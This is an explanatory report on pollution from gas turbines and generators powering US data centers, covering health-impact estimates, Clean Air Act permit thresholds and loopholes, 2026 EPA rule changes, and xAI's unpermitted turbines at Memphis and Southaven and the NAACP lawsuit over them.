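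The largest increase, 0.137 µg/m³, is in Sterling, which has 31,100 residents. By the same rule of thumb, Sterling would have about one additional death every three years.

The permit limit is a better guide to actual emissions for the turbines than for backup generators, because the turbines supply everyday power. Actual emissions could still be well below the limit, and the estimated deaths would then fall roughly in proportion. The estimate could also be too low because it omits ammonia. The turbines' SCR releases some, but Cork and Dominici left it out because the permit sets no annual limit on it.

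### Why Vantage rivals Southaven

Qiang and colleagues' main estimate for Southaven is 4.4 deaths a year, in the middle of the range for Vantage. But the Southaven fleet emits about 1,900 metric tons of NOx a year, and Vantage's permit allows 86. At Southaven's rate of deaths per ton, that much NOx would cause about 0.2 deaths a year.

The totals are similar mainly because the studies counted different pollutants. Qiang and colleagues counted only the nitrate particles that form from NOx, while Cork and Dominici also counted ozone, sulfur dioxide and 51 metric tons of directly emitted PM2.5. A ton of directly emitted PM2.5 does much more harm than a ton of NOx, because people can breathe it in straight away, while only part of the NOx becomes particles.

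Vantage also has more people nearby, with about 2.5 million living in census tracts where the modeled increase in pollution exceeds 0.01 µg/m³. The Vantage study assumes maximum permitted emissions, while the Southaven study estimates how the turbines actually ran. COBRA's formulas also predict a steeper rise in deaths as pollution increases. Using the steeper of its two formulas raises the Southaven estimate to 8.5 deaths.

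The ozone results are harder to reconcile. COBRA attributes $12 million of Vantage's annual damage to ozone, whereas Qiang and colleagues found that including ozone raised the value of cutting NOx from turbines by only about a fifth. Per ton of NOx, the Vantage ozone figure is roughly 20 times theirs. The denser population around Vantage and the plant's emissions of unburned fuel may explain some of the gap, but the Vantage ozone estimate deserves caution. Without ozone, the estimated annual damage is $41 million to $87 million.

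If both studies had counted the same things in the same way, Southaven would almost certainly have come out well ahead.

### On-site power compared with the grid

Qiang and colleagues also compared the harm from a megawatt-hour generated at Southaven with the harm from a megawatt-hour of grid power.

Per MWh, NOx from Southaven's turbines does about 3.6 times as much damage as NOx from the grid. The turbines emit only about twice as much NOx per MWh, averaged over units with and without SCR, so each ton must also do more harm, probably because the turbines are on the edge of a large city.

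However, the total is about equal once the researchers add sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles, because some of the grid's power comes from coal plants, which emit a lot of both. If all the turbines had SCR, their total damage would be lower than the grid's in every model the team tried, even counting the ammonia that SCR releases.

This result is specific to the region, and turbines like those at Southaven would compare less favorably with grid power where the grid burns less coal. The comparison also leaves out the direct effects of NO2, such as asthma attacks, which mostly affect people who live near the turbines.

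The people harmed can also change greatly even when the total number of illnesses and deaths stays the same. For example, moving electricity generation from a distant coal plant to Southaven reduces pollution for people downwind of the coal plant but increases it for people in southern Memphis.

### Where the deaths occur

Most people who die from the pollution of power plants supplying data centers probably live far from any data center. Chen and colleagues found a "systematic mismatch" between the places that host data centers and the places where the deaths occur. The effects are strongest in the Midwest, where coal plants meet much of the extra demand and the air contains enough ammonia to help particles form. Across the affected regions, data centers' electricity use raises average PM2.5 by 0.02 to 0.08 µg/m³, with local increases peaking at about 0.2 µg/m³.

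Han and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants generate some of the power for data centers in neighboring Virginia. In the most affected county, the health cost per household is about seven times the national average and 200 times the cost in the least affected county.

Total damage depends more on the number of people exposed than on each person's risk. Muller finds the largest damage in big cities, including Houston, Dallas and Chicago. Los Angeles and Boston also have significant totals, because even tiny increases in PM2.5 there affect millions of people.

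Even pollution from on-site generators harms people in other counties and states. Loudoun County has the most data centers in Virginia, but it ranks only tenth in Han's estimates of the health cost per household from the state's backup generators, at about $30 a year. The City of Fairfax ranks first, at about $100, and three Maryland counties rank above Loudoun. Of the deaths estimated for Southaven, 35% are in Tennessee and 18% are in Mississippi, with the rest farther away.

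These models are too coarse to show differences in risk within a county, which are the subject of most of the argument about race and income.

### Race, income and cause

The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI) studied the neighborhoods within a mile of 550 data centers, just under 10% of those in the United States. About 4 million people live there. People of color make up a larger share of residents than in the median US community, and the neighborhoods with the worst air had the highest shares. The neighborhoods weren't unusually poor by national standards, but within states, the poorer ones tended to have more NO2 and diesel particles.

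The racial pattern was weaker when EDGI compared neighborhoods with others in the same state. That suggests part of the pattern reflects which states and cities attract data centers, since those places may be more diverse and more polluted than the rest of the country. EDGI's pollution data cover all sources, so the study can't show how much pollution the data centers add.

A statistic from California has the same problem. The Center for Health Journalism reports that 82% of the state's data centers are in areas with poor air quality. Many Californians live in such areas, and readers can't tell whether 82% is unusual without knowing how many do.

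Estimates for a single plant avoid part of this difficulty, because they model only that plant's pollution. Cork and Dominici compared census tracts by how much PM2.5 the Vantage plant would add:

| | Tracts above 0.01 µg/m³ | Tracts above 0.1 µg/m³ | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2.5 million | 54,700 | 8.6 million |
| Hispanic | 15% | 40% | 10% |
| Black | 14% | 7% | 19% |
| Below the poverty line | 7% | 6.5% | 10% |
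| Median household income | $154,200 | $136,000 | $100,600 |

Compared with other Virginians, the people with the highest exposure are much more likely to be Hispanic but less likely to be Black or poor. Their incomes are high for the state but somewhat low for the area around the plant. Researchers at VCU found a link between backup generators and lower income across Northern Virginia, but found no link with race.

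Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) counted 59 turbines in Southaven for Colossus 2, based on communications between regulators and xAI's representatives. According to Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026), about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. The satellite study's figure for the Tennessee side of the NO2 hotspot is nearly the same, but the share for the whole hotspot, including Mississippi, is 76%.

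Reuters also had manufacturers' emissions data for 30 of the Southaven turbines. It calculated that they could emit nearly 2,500 short tons of NOx, 4,000 tons of carbon monoxide and 22 tons of formaldehyde a year if they ran continuously at 80% of capacity, according to Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026).

That is about 2,270 metric tons of NOx from 30 turbines, more than Qiang and colleagues estimate for the entire fleet. The assumption of nonstop operation probably explains much of the difference. Nicholas Mailloux, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Reuters that the NOx would put the site on a par with the 25 highest-emitting US gas plants. His comparison uses potential emissions for the turbines but actual emissions for the other plants, so it somewhat exaggerates Southaven's rank.

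Reuters reports that the nearby Black communities already have unusually high rates of lung disease. People with damaged lungs are more vulnerable to new pollution, though the turbines can't have caused disease that predates them.

There is strong evidence that the turbines' pollution reaches mostly Black neighborhoods, but much weaker evidence on why the turbines are there. Developers may expect less resistance from Black or poor communities, or they may look for cheap land, pipelines and industrial zoning, which are often near those communities because of earlier decisions. Both explanations can be true.

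Reuters compared xAI's Southaven power project with a 2022 study of where power plants are located in US cities, according to UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Pollution from unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026). A pattern across many cities makes it less likely that Southaven is a coincidence, but it can't show why xAI chose this site. Records of the other sites the company considered would be better evidence of its reasons.

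Residents' health affects how much harm a given dose of pollution causes. COBRA and AP4 use death rates for whole counties, so they underestimate deaths from pollution near the turbines if residents there die at higher rates than others in their county. They also underestimate these deaths if the same exposure is more dangerous for Black residents, as the national Medicare study by Di and colleagues suggests.

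## When does a generator need an air permit, and where are the gaps?

In the United States, a company that wants to install a large stationary engine or turbine usually needs an air permit before it starts building. The permit's requirements depend mostly on how much the whole site could emit in a year. Companies can avoid the strictest category by agreeing to run their engines for fewer hours, and some have run trailer-mounted turbines without a permit by treating them as mobile equipment.

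### Federal standards and state permits

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA limits the concentrations of NO2, PM2.5, ozone and a few other pollutants in outdoor air. Each state writes a plan for meeting those limits, including its own permit rules. Once EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. State and local agencies issue most air permits for data centers, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, a guidance page for developers.

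EPA also sets emission standards for particular kinds of new equipment, such as turbines. These "new source performance standards" are a minimum, and a permit can require more.

The strictest permits are for major sources. Where the air meets federal limits, a plant generally counts as major if it could emit 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, as NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), from the civil rights organization's lawsuit against xAI, explains. (For some industries, including large steam-electric plants, the threshold is 100 tons. US permits use short tons, which are about 9% lighter than metric tons.)

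Before building a major source of air pollution, a company must show by computer modelling that its emissions won't push air pollution over a federal limit, and the public gets a chance to comment. The plant must also meet an emissions limit based on best available control technology (BACT), the largest reduction the permitting agency considers achievable for that plant after weighing energy, environmental and economic impacts. The agency sets this limit case by case during permitting, so a plant that doesn't go through the process has no BACT limit.

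Toxic pollutants have separate thresholds of 10 tons a year for any single pollutant and 25 tons for all of them combined. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the NOx threshold, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, nearly twice the threshold for a single toxic pollutant.

In areas that officially violate the ozone limit, the NOx threshold falls from 100 tons to 10 as the ozone problem gets worse. A company that builds a major source there must meet the lowest achievable emission rate, with little allowance for cost, and offset its emissions with reductions from other sources. But an area's official status can lag behind its air quality. According to the NAACP, monitors in DeSoto County, where Southaven is, have recorded ozone above the limit for several years. The county still officially meets the limit, so the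 250-ton threshold applies.

A plant below the thresholds is a minor source. It usually still needs a state permit, but federal law doesn't require BACT for it.

Once a major source is running, it also needs a Title V operating permit, which sets out its pollution requirements for five years at a time. The state must take comments on the draft for at least 30 days, and EPA has 45 days to object, according to E&E News' *EPA plan would let work start on data centers, power plants*. Violations can cost up to $124,426 a day. If regulators don't act, private parties can bring a citizen suit.

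### Fifty diesel engines and a cap on hours

The thresholds apply to a site's potential to emit, which is the most it could release in a year under its physical and legally enforceable limits. For equipment with no limit on its hours, the calculation assumes it runs at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year. Backup generators run far less than that, so EPA advised in 1995 that 500 hours is an "appropriate default assumption" for emergency generators. Agencies can use another figure if, for example, local outage records justify it.

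Take a data center with fifty diesel generators of 2.5 MW each. The federal Tier 2 limit for engines this large is 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the potential to emit is:

50 engines × 2,500 kW × 500 hours × 6.4 g = 400 million g

That is 400 metric tons, or about 440 short tons, which makes the site a major source even where the air is clean. If the permit limits each engine to 100 hours a year, the total from the same engines falls to about 88 short tons, and the site becomes a minor source in most of the country. Lawyers call this a "synthetic minor" source.

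The table gives the number of hours at which this site would reach each threshold for NOx:

| Threshold (short tons a year) | Where it applies | Hours per engine |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Areas that meet the ozone limit | 283 |
| 100 | Marginal or moderate ozone violations | 113 |
| 50 | Serious violations | 57 |
| 25 | Severe violations | 28 |
| 10 | Extreme violations | 11 |

The 6.4-gram figure is approximate. The Tier 2 limit covers NOx and unburned hydrocarbons together, and manufacturers certify engines on their average emissions across several load levels, so an engine may emit more than the limit at full power. Permit writers often use the manufacturer's figures instead.

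A cap counts only if regulators can enforce it. For instance, a permit might limit hours or fuel and require a meter on each engine and a log that inspectors can check.

The 100-hour cap cuts what the site may legally emit by 80%, which protects neighbors in a year with long outages. It probably changes little in an ordinary year, because generators in Virginia often run for only 10 to 20 hours. The operator gives up the right to run through a five-day outage and in return avoids a BACT review, which might have required cleaner engines. Cleaner engines would also keep the site under the threshold. At the Tier 4 limit of 0.67 grams, all fifty engines could run for 500 hours and emit about 46 short tons.

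Some permits set emissions limits just below the threshold. One for the power developer VoltaGrid in Texas allows 49.97 tons of NOx a year, 60 pounds less than the 50-ton threshold, according to Axios' *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (2026).

### Turbines on wheels

The Clean Air Act requires permits for stationary sources, such as power plants and factories. For mobile sources, such as cars, trucks and construction machines, manufacturers must instead certify that the engines meet emission standards. A portable diesel generator on a building site counts as a "nonroad engine" and is regulated as a mobile source. This is sensible for contractors, who would otherwise need a new permit for every job.

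A portable generator loses its nonroad status, and with it the exemption, if its operator keeps it or plans to keep it at one location for at least 12 months, according to the federal regulation reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. An operator who intends to keep a generator in place for two years therefore can't claim the exemption even in the first year. Replacing the engine with another that does the same job doesn't restart the 12-month count.

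It is much less clear whether the exemption covers gas turbines. The argument that it does is that the federal definition of "engine" includes "a gas turbine engine", as J. J. Keller shows, and that a turbine on a trailer is portable. Mississippi's permit rules exempt "mobile sources", and the state accepted xAI's turbines as mobile on the condition that each stay for less than 12 months.

The NAACP, whose case is in federal court, argues that turbines this size have never qualified as nonroad engines. Under the Act, an engine can't be a nonroad engine if it is subject to a performance standard for stationary sources. EPA has had such standards for turbines since 1979. The 2006 version covers turbines that burn at least 10 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 1 MW. Under that standard, a turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working,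 even if it is mounted "on a vehicle for portability".

The regulations seem to favor the NAACP. For piston engines, the *Code of Federal Regulations* excludes nonroad engines from its definition of "stationary", but that definition doesn't apply to turbines. The 2006 turbine standard has no equivalent exception. EPA wrote a conditional exception for portable turbines only in January 2026, which it would have had little reason to do if they were already exempt. The law firm Clark Hill also notes that the current definition of a nonroad engine doesn't identify turbines as nonroad engines.

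The exemption matters more for turbines than for diesels. A portable diesel still has to meet EPA's nonroad emission standards for its engine class, but EPA has no such standards for turbines, so a turbine that a state treats as mobile may have no federal emission limit.

The Southaven site has both permitted and unpermitted generators. The permit for xAI's permanent power plant requires selective catalytic reduction and continuous NOx monitoring, and it limits ammonia slip, according to Qiang and colleagues. The temporary generators have no permit or continuous monitoring and run under a letter and agreed orders from the state.

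### The "temporary" turbine category

On January 15, 2026, EPA published new performance standards for turbines whose construction began after December 13, 2024. The standards include a category for temporary turbines, which can stay in place for up to 24 months.

The 24-month limit is easy to confuse with the 12-month limit, which helps determine whether a machine is stationary at all. The 24-month limit determines which emission standard applies to a stationary turbine, and that turbine can still need a permit. *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that the new rule could complicate xAI's expansion.

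EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) gives the following limits for new turbines that burn natural gas, in parts per million (ppm) of NOx in the exhaust. Utilization is a turbine's annual output as a share of its maximum annual output.

| Turbine | Utilization | NOx limit | Based on SCR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 850 MMBtu an hour) | Over 45% | 5 ppm | Yes |
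| Large, at least 38% efficient | Up to 45% | 25 ppm | No |
| Large, less than 38% efficient | Up to 45% | 9 ppm | No |
| Medium (over 50, up to 850) | Over 45% | 15 ppm | No |
| Medium | Up to 45% | 25 ppm | No |
| Small (up to 50) | Any | 25 ppm | No |
| Temporary, small or medium | Any | 25 ppm | No |

A turbine at the 850 MMBtu cutoff generates roughly 90 to 100 MW, so the trailer-mounted units at data centers, typically 13 to 25 MW, count as medium. A limit of 25 ppm is about 0.35 kg of NOx per MWh for the most common model at Southaven, which is almost exactly what that model emits with water injection and no SCR.

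For a medium turbine that runs most of the time, temporary status raises the NOx limit from 15 to 25 ppm. If a 25 MW turbine runs all year at 80% load, the higher limit allows about 24 more metric tons of NOx.

These limits apply only when a turbine runs at 70% of its rating or more. Below that, the general limit is 96 ppm, or 150 ppm for turbines that burn up to 300 MMBtu an hour. If a turbine drops below 70% at any point in an hour, the looser limit applies to the whole hour, according to EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). Data centers with a lot of spare capacity may run each turbine at 59% to 77% of its rating, so some of their turbines could spend much of the year under the looser limit. The standard would allow those turbines to emit up to that limit, though they might emit less.

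The 24-month limit for temporary turbines starts when the turbine begins operating and keeps running even while it is switched off. Under *What are the requirements for operating a stationary temporary combustion turbine?*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), replacing the turbine or moving it around the site doesn't restart the 24 months. A turbine that stays longer loses temporary status for its entire stay, and the operator may have been violating the ordinary standard from the first day.

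Proving compliance is much easier. The operator can do it by keeping on file a manufacturer's guarantee and one test from the previous five years. EPA doesn't require annual tests, so an increase in a turbine's emissions since its last test could go unnoticed for a long time.

In 2024 EPA proposed a limit of 3 ppm, based on SCR, for medium turbines that run at intermediate or high rates. It later decided that SCR wasn't the "best system of emission reduction" for medium turbines, a legal test that takes cost into account. But EPA acknowledges that most medium turbines that run for limited hours, mainly at power companies, already have SCR. Since SCR works on turbines this size, the dispute is mostly about whether it is worth the money.

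Clean Air Task Force's *EPA’s final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026) calls the final rule "far weaker" than the proposal. Sierra Club (2026) adds that some limits are weaker than those already in place for nearly two decades. The limit did rise, from 15 to 25 ppm, for large, efficient turbines that run less than 45% of the time. But EPA tightened other limits, including the one for small turbines that generate electricity, which fell from 42 to 25 ppm.

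EPA expects the rule to cut NOx by up to 296 tons a year by 2032, which is what the Southaven fleet emits in about seven weeks.

### When an emergency engine may run

Federal standards are looser for emergency engines because these engines rarely run. A large new diesel generator for emergencies has to meet only Tier 2 emission limits, while one for everyday power has to meet Tier 4. In return, the operator accepts limits on when the generator can run. It can run for up to 100 hours a year for maintenance and testing, and up to 50 of those hours can go to certain non-emergency uses, such as supporting a local power line that is close to overloading.

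Emergency hours have no limit under these standards, so a lot depends on what counts as an emergency. According to EPA's guidance page, running a generator under the Department of Energy's 2026 emergency orders counts as emergency use, so those hours don't come out of the 50. The orders covered grid shortages as well as threatened blackouts.

The permit may be stricter and cap all operation at 100 hours, in which case hours run under a federal order would normally count towards the cap. But the Federal Power Act protects a company from liability if obeying such an order forces it to break an environmental limit. In a summer of repeated grid emergencies, a site could therefore exceed the cap that made it a minor source without being liable, although grid operators have made little documented use of the orders so far.

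### One site or several

Thresholds work only if regulators add up the emissions from everything on a site. The first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit 1,700 tons of NOx in total. Even if all of it came from the 13 turbines without SCR, each would emit only about 130 tons, too little to make it a major source on its own.

Regulators generally count equipment as one source if it is on adjacent land, under common control and in the same industrial category. A company can avoid having its equipment counted together if any one of these conditions isn't met. If it could treat the fifty diesels in the example as two separate sites of 25, each site would have a potential to emit of 220 short tons at 500 hours, and both would be minor sources without any cap.

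EPA's guidance page links to decisions that make it easier to treat related facilities as separate sources. In 2018 the agency narrowed "common control" to the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air pollution rules. In 2019 it interpreted "adjacent" to mean physically close, so sites that work together but are not close to each other no longer count as one source. A data center and the independently owned power plant next door that sells it electricity might now count as separate sources, even though neither would be there without the other.

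Gibson Dunn (2025), a law firm that advises developers, says the linked material explains how to "ensure that emissions from nearby sites under common control are not counted together". People downwind breathe the combined exhaust, and CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) argues that several minor-source permits can obscure the total pollution from a cluster of data centers. However, companies often have ordinary business reasons for separate ownership, and the 2018 test is easier to apply than a general inquiry into how closely two firms cooperate.

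In July 2026, three groups gave notice that they intended to sue over two Texas projects, Axios reports. The groups allege that companies are dividing or limiting projects to qualify for minor-source permits.

The turbine standards don't account for clusters of turbines either. They limit the concentration of NOx in each turbine's exhaust, so sixty turbines can all comply while the site emits sixty times as much as one. When EPA issued the January rule, it acknowledged concerns about operating many temporary turbines in one place.

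### Pollution that crosses a state line

The state where a plant stands issues its permit, even if most of the exhaust goes elsewhere. Mississippi permits the Southaven turbines, but Qiang and colleagues estimate that 82% of the resulting deaths are in other states. They found that selective catalytic reduction (SCR) would cost more than the damage it would prevent within Mississippi, so a state that considered only its own interests would have little reason to require it.

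The Clean Air Act has some remedies for pollution that crosses state lines. A state's plan has to prevent its sources from contributing significantly to violations of air quality limits in another state. Before approving a major source, the state has to notify any neighboring state that the source's pollution may affect. A state, city or county can also petition EPA to act against a major source or a group of stationary sources in another state.

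None of these remedies works well for turbines that a state has classified as mobile. If no one applies for a permit, no permit notice goes out, and a petition would first have to establish that the turbines are stationary. The neighbor also has to connect the emissions to an air quality violation. In Memphis that violation would probably involve ozone, because the area already has too much of it, while NO2 levels in the air there are probably well below the limit.

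### Federal changes in 2026

The Trump administration is changing several of these rules to help developers build faster. As of mid-October, some changes were in effect and others were only proposals (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*).

| Change | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| New turbine standards, including the temporary category | Final since January; EPA corrected errors in the text later in the year |
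| Faster EPA review of operating permits | Guidance issued in May |
| No Acid Rain Program for off-grid power plants | Guidance issued in July |
| More construction before a permit | Proposed in May |
| No federal minimum for public participation in minor-source permits | Proposed |
| Nonroad standards for portable turbines | Proposal under White House review |

The operating-permit guidance encourages states to send a draft to EPA while the public is still commenting on it, instead of afterwards. This saves time, but EPA may finish its review before it has seen all the objections.

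The Acid Rain guidance covers "islanded" plants, which have no connection to the public grid, according to EPA (2026). Gas contains so little sulfur that the effect on acid rain should be small. The loss of emissions data may matter more. Power plants in the program generally have to measure their emissions continuously and report them by the hour, but an off-grid plant may now have no such federal duty. Researchers used this kind of data to rule out the two TVA plants near Southaven as the cause of the extra NO2.

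The construction proposal would redefine "begin actual construction" so that a developer could build parts that don't emit pollution, such as piping, wiring and cement pads (Truthout's examples), before it has a permit for a major source. Earthjustice's *Health and Green Groups Tell EPA* quotes John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, who objects that a project could be nearly built, with hundreds of millions of dollars spent, before anyone knows the health risks. The agency could still refuse the permit, and the developer would bear the loss. In practice, though, refusal is harder once a plant is half built. BACT takes cost into account, so a developer who has already poured the foundations could argue that making room for an SCR system has become too expensive.

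The public-participation proposal would let states decide whether and how to consult people about minor sources. It could have a large effect on data centers that cap their generators' hours. In the earlier example, the cap makes the site a minor source, so the proposal would remove the federal guarantee that neighbors hear about its fifty engines before the state approves them.

The nonroad proposal could matter most. In the January rule, EPA excluded portable turbines from the stationary standards provided they meet nonroad standards, which don't exist yet. If EPA adopts such standards, certified turbines would no longer count towards a site's emissions under New Source Review, according to Clark Hill. They would need no BACT review, modelling or public comment. Walke told Axios in September that senior EPA officials had described a "hasty" proposal driven by data centers. The proposal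 entered White House review in October. The Environmental Defense Fund expects it to weaken pollution limits (*Coming Soon*).

Proposals usually stay confidential during that review. The effect depends heavily on the emission limit chosen. A nonroad limit strict enough to require SCR would cut emissions from every new portable turbine, including those in states that now let turbines run without permits. Qiang and colleagues recommend standards that follow the equipment from site to site, which certification could provide. A limit of 25 ppm would give legal protection to turbines like those at Southaven. Neither limit would restrict how many turbines a company could put beside a neighborhood.

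### The case for faster permits

Supporters argue that permits take time without always making the air cleaner. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin has said the construction proposal would solve problems that have "held up critical American infrastructure". The White House describes data centers as a source of growth and part of a race with China over AI. EPA adds that faster reviews would reduce building costs, keep the grid reliable and hold down electricity prices.

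The argument is strongest where a rule delays work that doesn't pollute, such as laying cable. A developer willing to risk its own money could save months by starting that work early. Minor sources also include laundromats and car repair shops, and EPA spokesperson Carolyn Holran told PBS that states should choose how to handle their permits. She also said the proposal doesn't require any state to change its program.

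EPA makes a similar case for the temporary turbine category. Getting a permit can take longer than the power is needed, for instance after a natural disaster. Slow permits can also increase pollution if a developer runs leased turbines without SCR while it waits for approval to build a cleaner plant.

Holran told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) that the public-participation proposal "does not alter emission standards or weaken environmental protections". It is correct that the proposal doesn't alter emission standards, and neither does the construction proposal. The claim about environmental protections is more doubtful, because a major source's BACT limit is set through the permitting procedure, and for a minor source, public comments may be the only outside check on whether the company has counted all its engines.

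The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, says that faster building and strong environmental safeguards "are not mutually exclusive". A state could in principle achieve both by offering quick approval to any plant that installs SCR, monitors its exhaust continuously and counts every unit on the site. The federal changes so far speed up approval without requiring most of these measures.

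## How did xAI run gas turbines without permits in Memphis and Southaven?

xAI started both of its Memphis-area power plants without air permits because the local regulator agreed each time that the turbines didn't need any. In Memphis that regulator was the county health department, and in Southaven it was the state of Mississippi. Opponents could only challenge the turbines once they were there. At Southaven, 15 months passed between the arrival of the first turbines and a federal court's ruling on the exemption.

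### Colossus 1 in Memphis

xAI opened Colossus 1 in the summer of 2024 in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis. The grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, took the view that turbines staying in one place for less than 364 days didn't need one. Since xAI had no permit to apply for, residents had no application to read or comment on.

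They also had trouble finding out how many turbines there were. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs showing 35. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, who supported the project and pointed to the tax revenue it would bring, said that only 15 were switched on. The law center then had the site photographed with a thermal camera, which detects running turbines by the heat of their exhaust. The images showed 33 turbines giving off heat, so the mayor's figure was clearly wrong at the time they were taken.

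In June 2025 the law center notified xAI, on behalf of the NAACP, that it intended to sue. It alleges that xAI "installed and operated at least 35 combustion turbines" without permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), a summary of press coverage. (Reports on the later Southaven lawsuit sometimes repeat this number, but the 35 turbines were in Memphis.)

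In July 2025 the health department issued a permit for 15 turbines with SCR, and opponents appealed. The permit set rules for the future but left open whether the first year of operation had been legal.

### Mississippi's letter

That month, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, about a mile from the new Colossus 2 data center and just across the state line. On July 25, xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company planned to "build energy resources" there, starting with temporary gas turbines.

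The department replied four days later in a two-paragraph letter, which the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes. The department called the turbines exempt because they were "mobile", since each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary", since each would be on the site for less than 12 months.

Mississippi's permit rules exempt mobile sources, but the NAACP says in its complaint that none of the fifteen kinds of exemption in the rules is for temporary equipment. If that is right, a turbine removed after 11 months needs a permit just as one kept for 20 years does, and the state's position depends entirely on whether mounting the turbines on trailers makes them mobile sources.

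The NAACP also argues that the plant doesn't look mobile. Workers laid concrete pads for the turbines, ran gas and power lines to them, and installed at least ten transformers. The SCR units have stacks about as tall as a three-story building. This is good evidence that xAI meant to generate power at the site for years. It is weaker evidence that any particular turbine would stay, because the company was planning a permanent plant there and could reuse much of the infrastructure.

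### From 3 turbines to 57

Emails to the state from xAI's consultant, Trinity Consultants, show that the number of turbines xAI planned to install grew from 16 in August 2025 to 17 by September 6 and 18 four days later. In December the consultant announced nine more.

| Date | Turbines on site | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | Consultant's email |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | Aerial photograph |
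| January 3, 2026 | At least 27 | Aerial photograph |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | Satellite photograph |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |

The June figure comes from Mississippi Today, a nonprofit newsroom, whose story appears in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The satellite study published in November 2026 lists 68 mobile turbines. (The NAACP's brief says that all 18 of the first turbines were on site by the end of August 2025. That doesn't fit the emails quoted in its own complaint, which describe the eighteenth as still to come on September 10.)

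The state had based its exemption on features of each turbine, so adding more of them didn't trigger a new review.

A thermal image from October 31, 2025 shows at least nine of the 18 turbines running. The news organization Floodlight filmed unpermitted turbines with a thermal drone in early 2026. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* dates that footage to nearly two weeks after EPA "ruled such turbines require permits". The quote refers to EPA's January 2026 turbine rule, not a decision about xAI's plant.

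Nobody seriously disputes that the turbines ran. The consultant told the state in December 2025 that the first 18 were operational.

Some of the unpermitted turbines had pollution controls. According to the consultant, xAI fitted the smaller ones (13 MW each) with SCR and an oxidation catalyst. On the larger ones it used water injection, which cuts NOx by much less. When there were 27 turbines, 14 had SCR. The satellite study's later list of 68 turbines also had 14 with SCR, so the share had fallen from about half to about a fifth.

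### A permit for a different plant

MZX Tech applied for a permit at Southaven on August 22, 2025, but only for the turbines of a planned permanent plant. It revised the application in January 2026, and Mississippi issued the permit on March 11, 2026. Meanwhile, the temporary turbines kept generating power next to the site of the planned plant.

Under Mississippi's rules, getting a permit doesn't release a company from liability for equipment it built or ran without one.

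The permanent plant's application contains some of the NAACP's better evidence. MZX Tech's own modelling found that emissions from that plant would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 km away. These levels are screening thresholds. An applicant that exceeds one has to study the combined effect of its plant and other sources, and the air may still meet the health standard. The NAACP's brief therefore overstates this finding when it describes the affected area as one of "dangerous air quality impacts". But the NAACP is right that if a plant with SCR has a noticeable effect 20 km away, a larger source at the same address probably does too.

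In July and September 2026, Mississippi and the company entered into agreed orders covering the temporary generators. These settlements with the regulator don't go through the same review as permits. Most of the turbines without SCR now have to leave between March and July 2027. Any that arrived in 2025 will by then have been in Southaven for at least 14 months, longer than the "less than twelve" months that made them temporary in the state's letter.

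### How much the turbines could emit, and how much they probably did

The NAACP's figures are for potential emissions, while the satellite study estimated actual ones. All the figures below are in short tons of NOx a year:

| Turbines | NOx | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 27 temporary turbines | 1,733 | Potential, alleged in court |
| 33 temporary turbines, April 14, 2026 | 2,508 | Potential, alleged in court |
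| Temporary fleet, April to July 2026 | About 2,100 | Estimate of actual emissions, scaled up to a year |
| Permanent plant | About 425 | Projected for the permit |

The third row covers a growing fleet that had more than 33 turbines for most of the period, so it doesn't mean that 33 turbines emitted 84% of their potential.

Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a newer and much higher allegation of more than 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. In the headline, the plant is "allegedly" emitting these amounts, but they are most likely also potential emissions, for a fleet about twice the size of April's.

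The NAACP also says that the plant was "far-and-away" the largest industrial source of NOx in the Memphis area when it had 27 turbines. That isn't a fair comparison, because it uses the plant's potential emissions but the next largest source's actual emissions, 743 tons. The conclusion is still probably right for 2026, since the plant's actual emissions are estimated at nearly three times that amount.

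### What the NAACP is suing over

On February 13, 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference sent xAI, the state and EPA a notice of the violations they alleged. The Clean Air Act requires 60 days' notice for most citizen suits, which gives regulators time to act first. No regulator acted, and on April 14 the two groups, represented by Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in northern Mississippi.

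They make three main claims:

- xAI built and ran the turbines without the construction permit that Mississippi requires for any new stationary source, large or small.
- The plant is a major source, so it also needed the stricter permit for major sources.
- The plant is a major source of formaldehyde, so it had to meet EPA's rules for toxic pollutants, including those on testing and monitoring.

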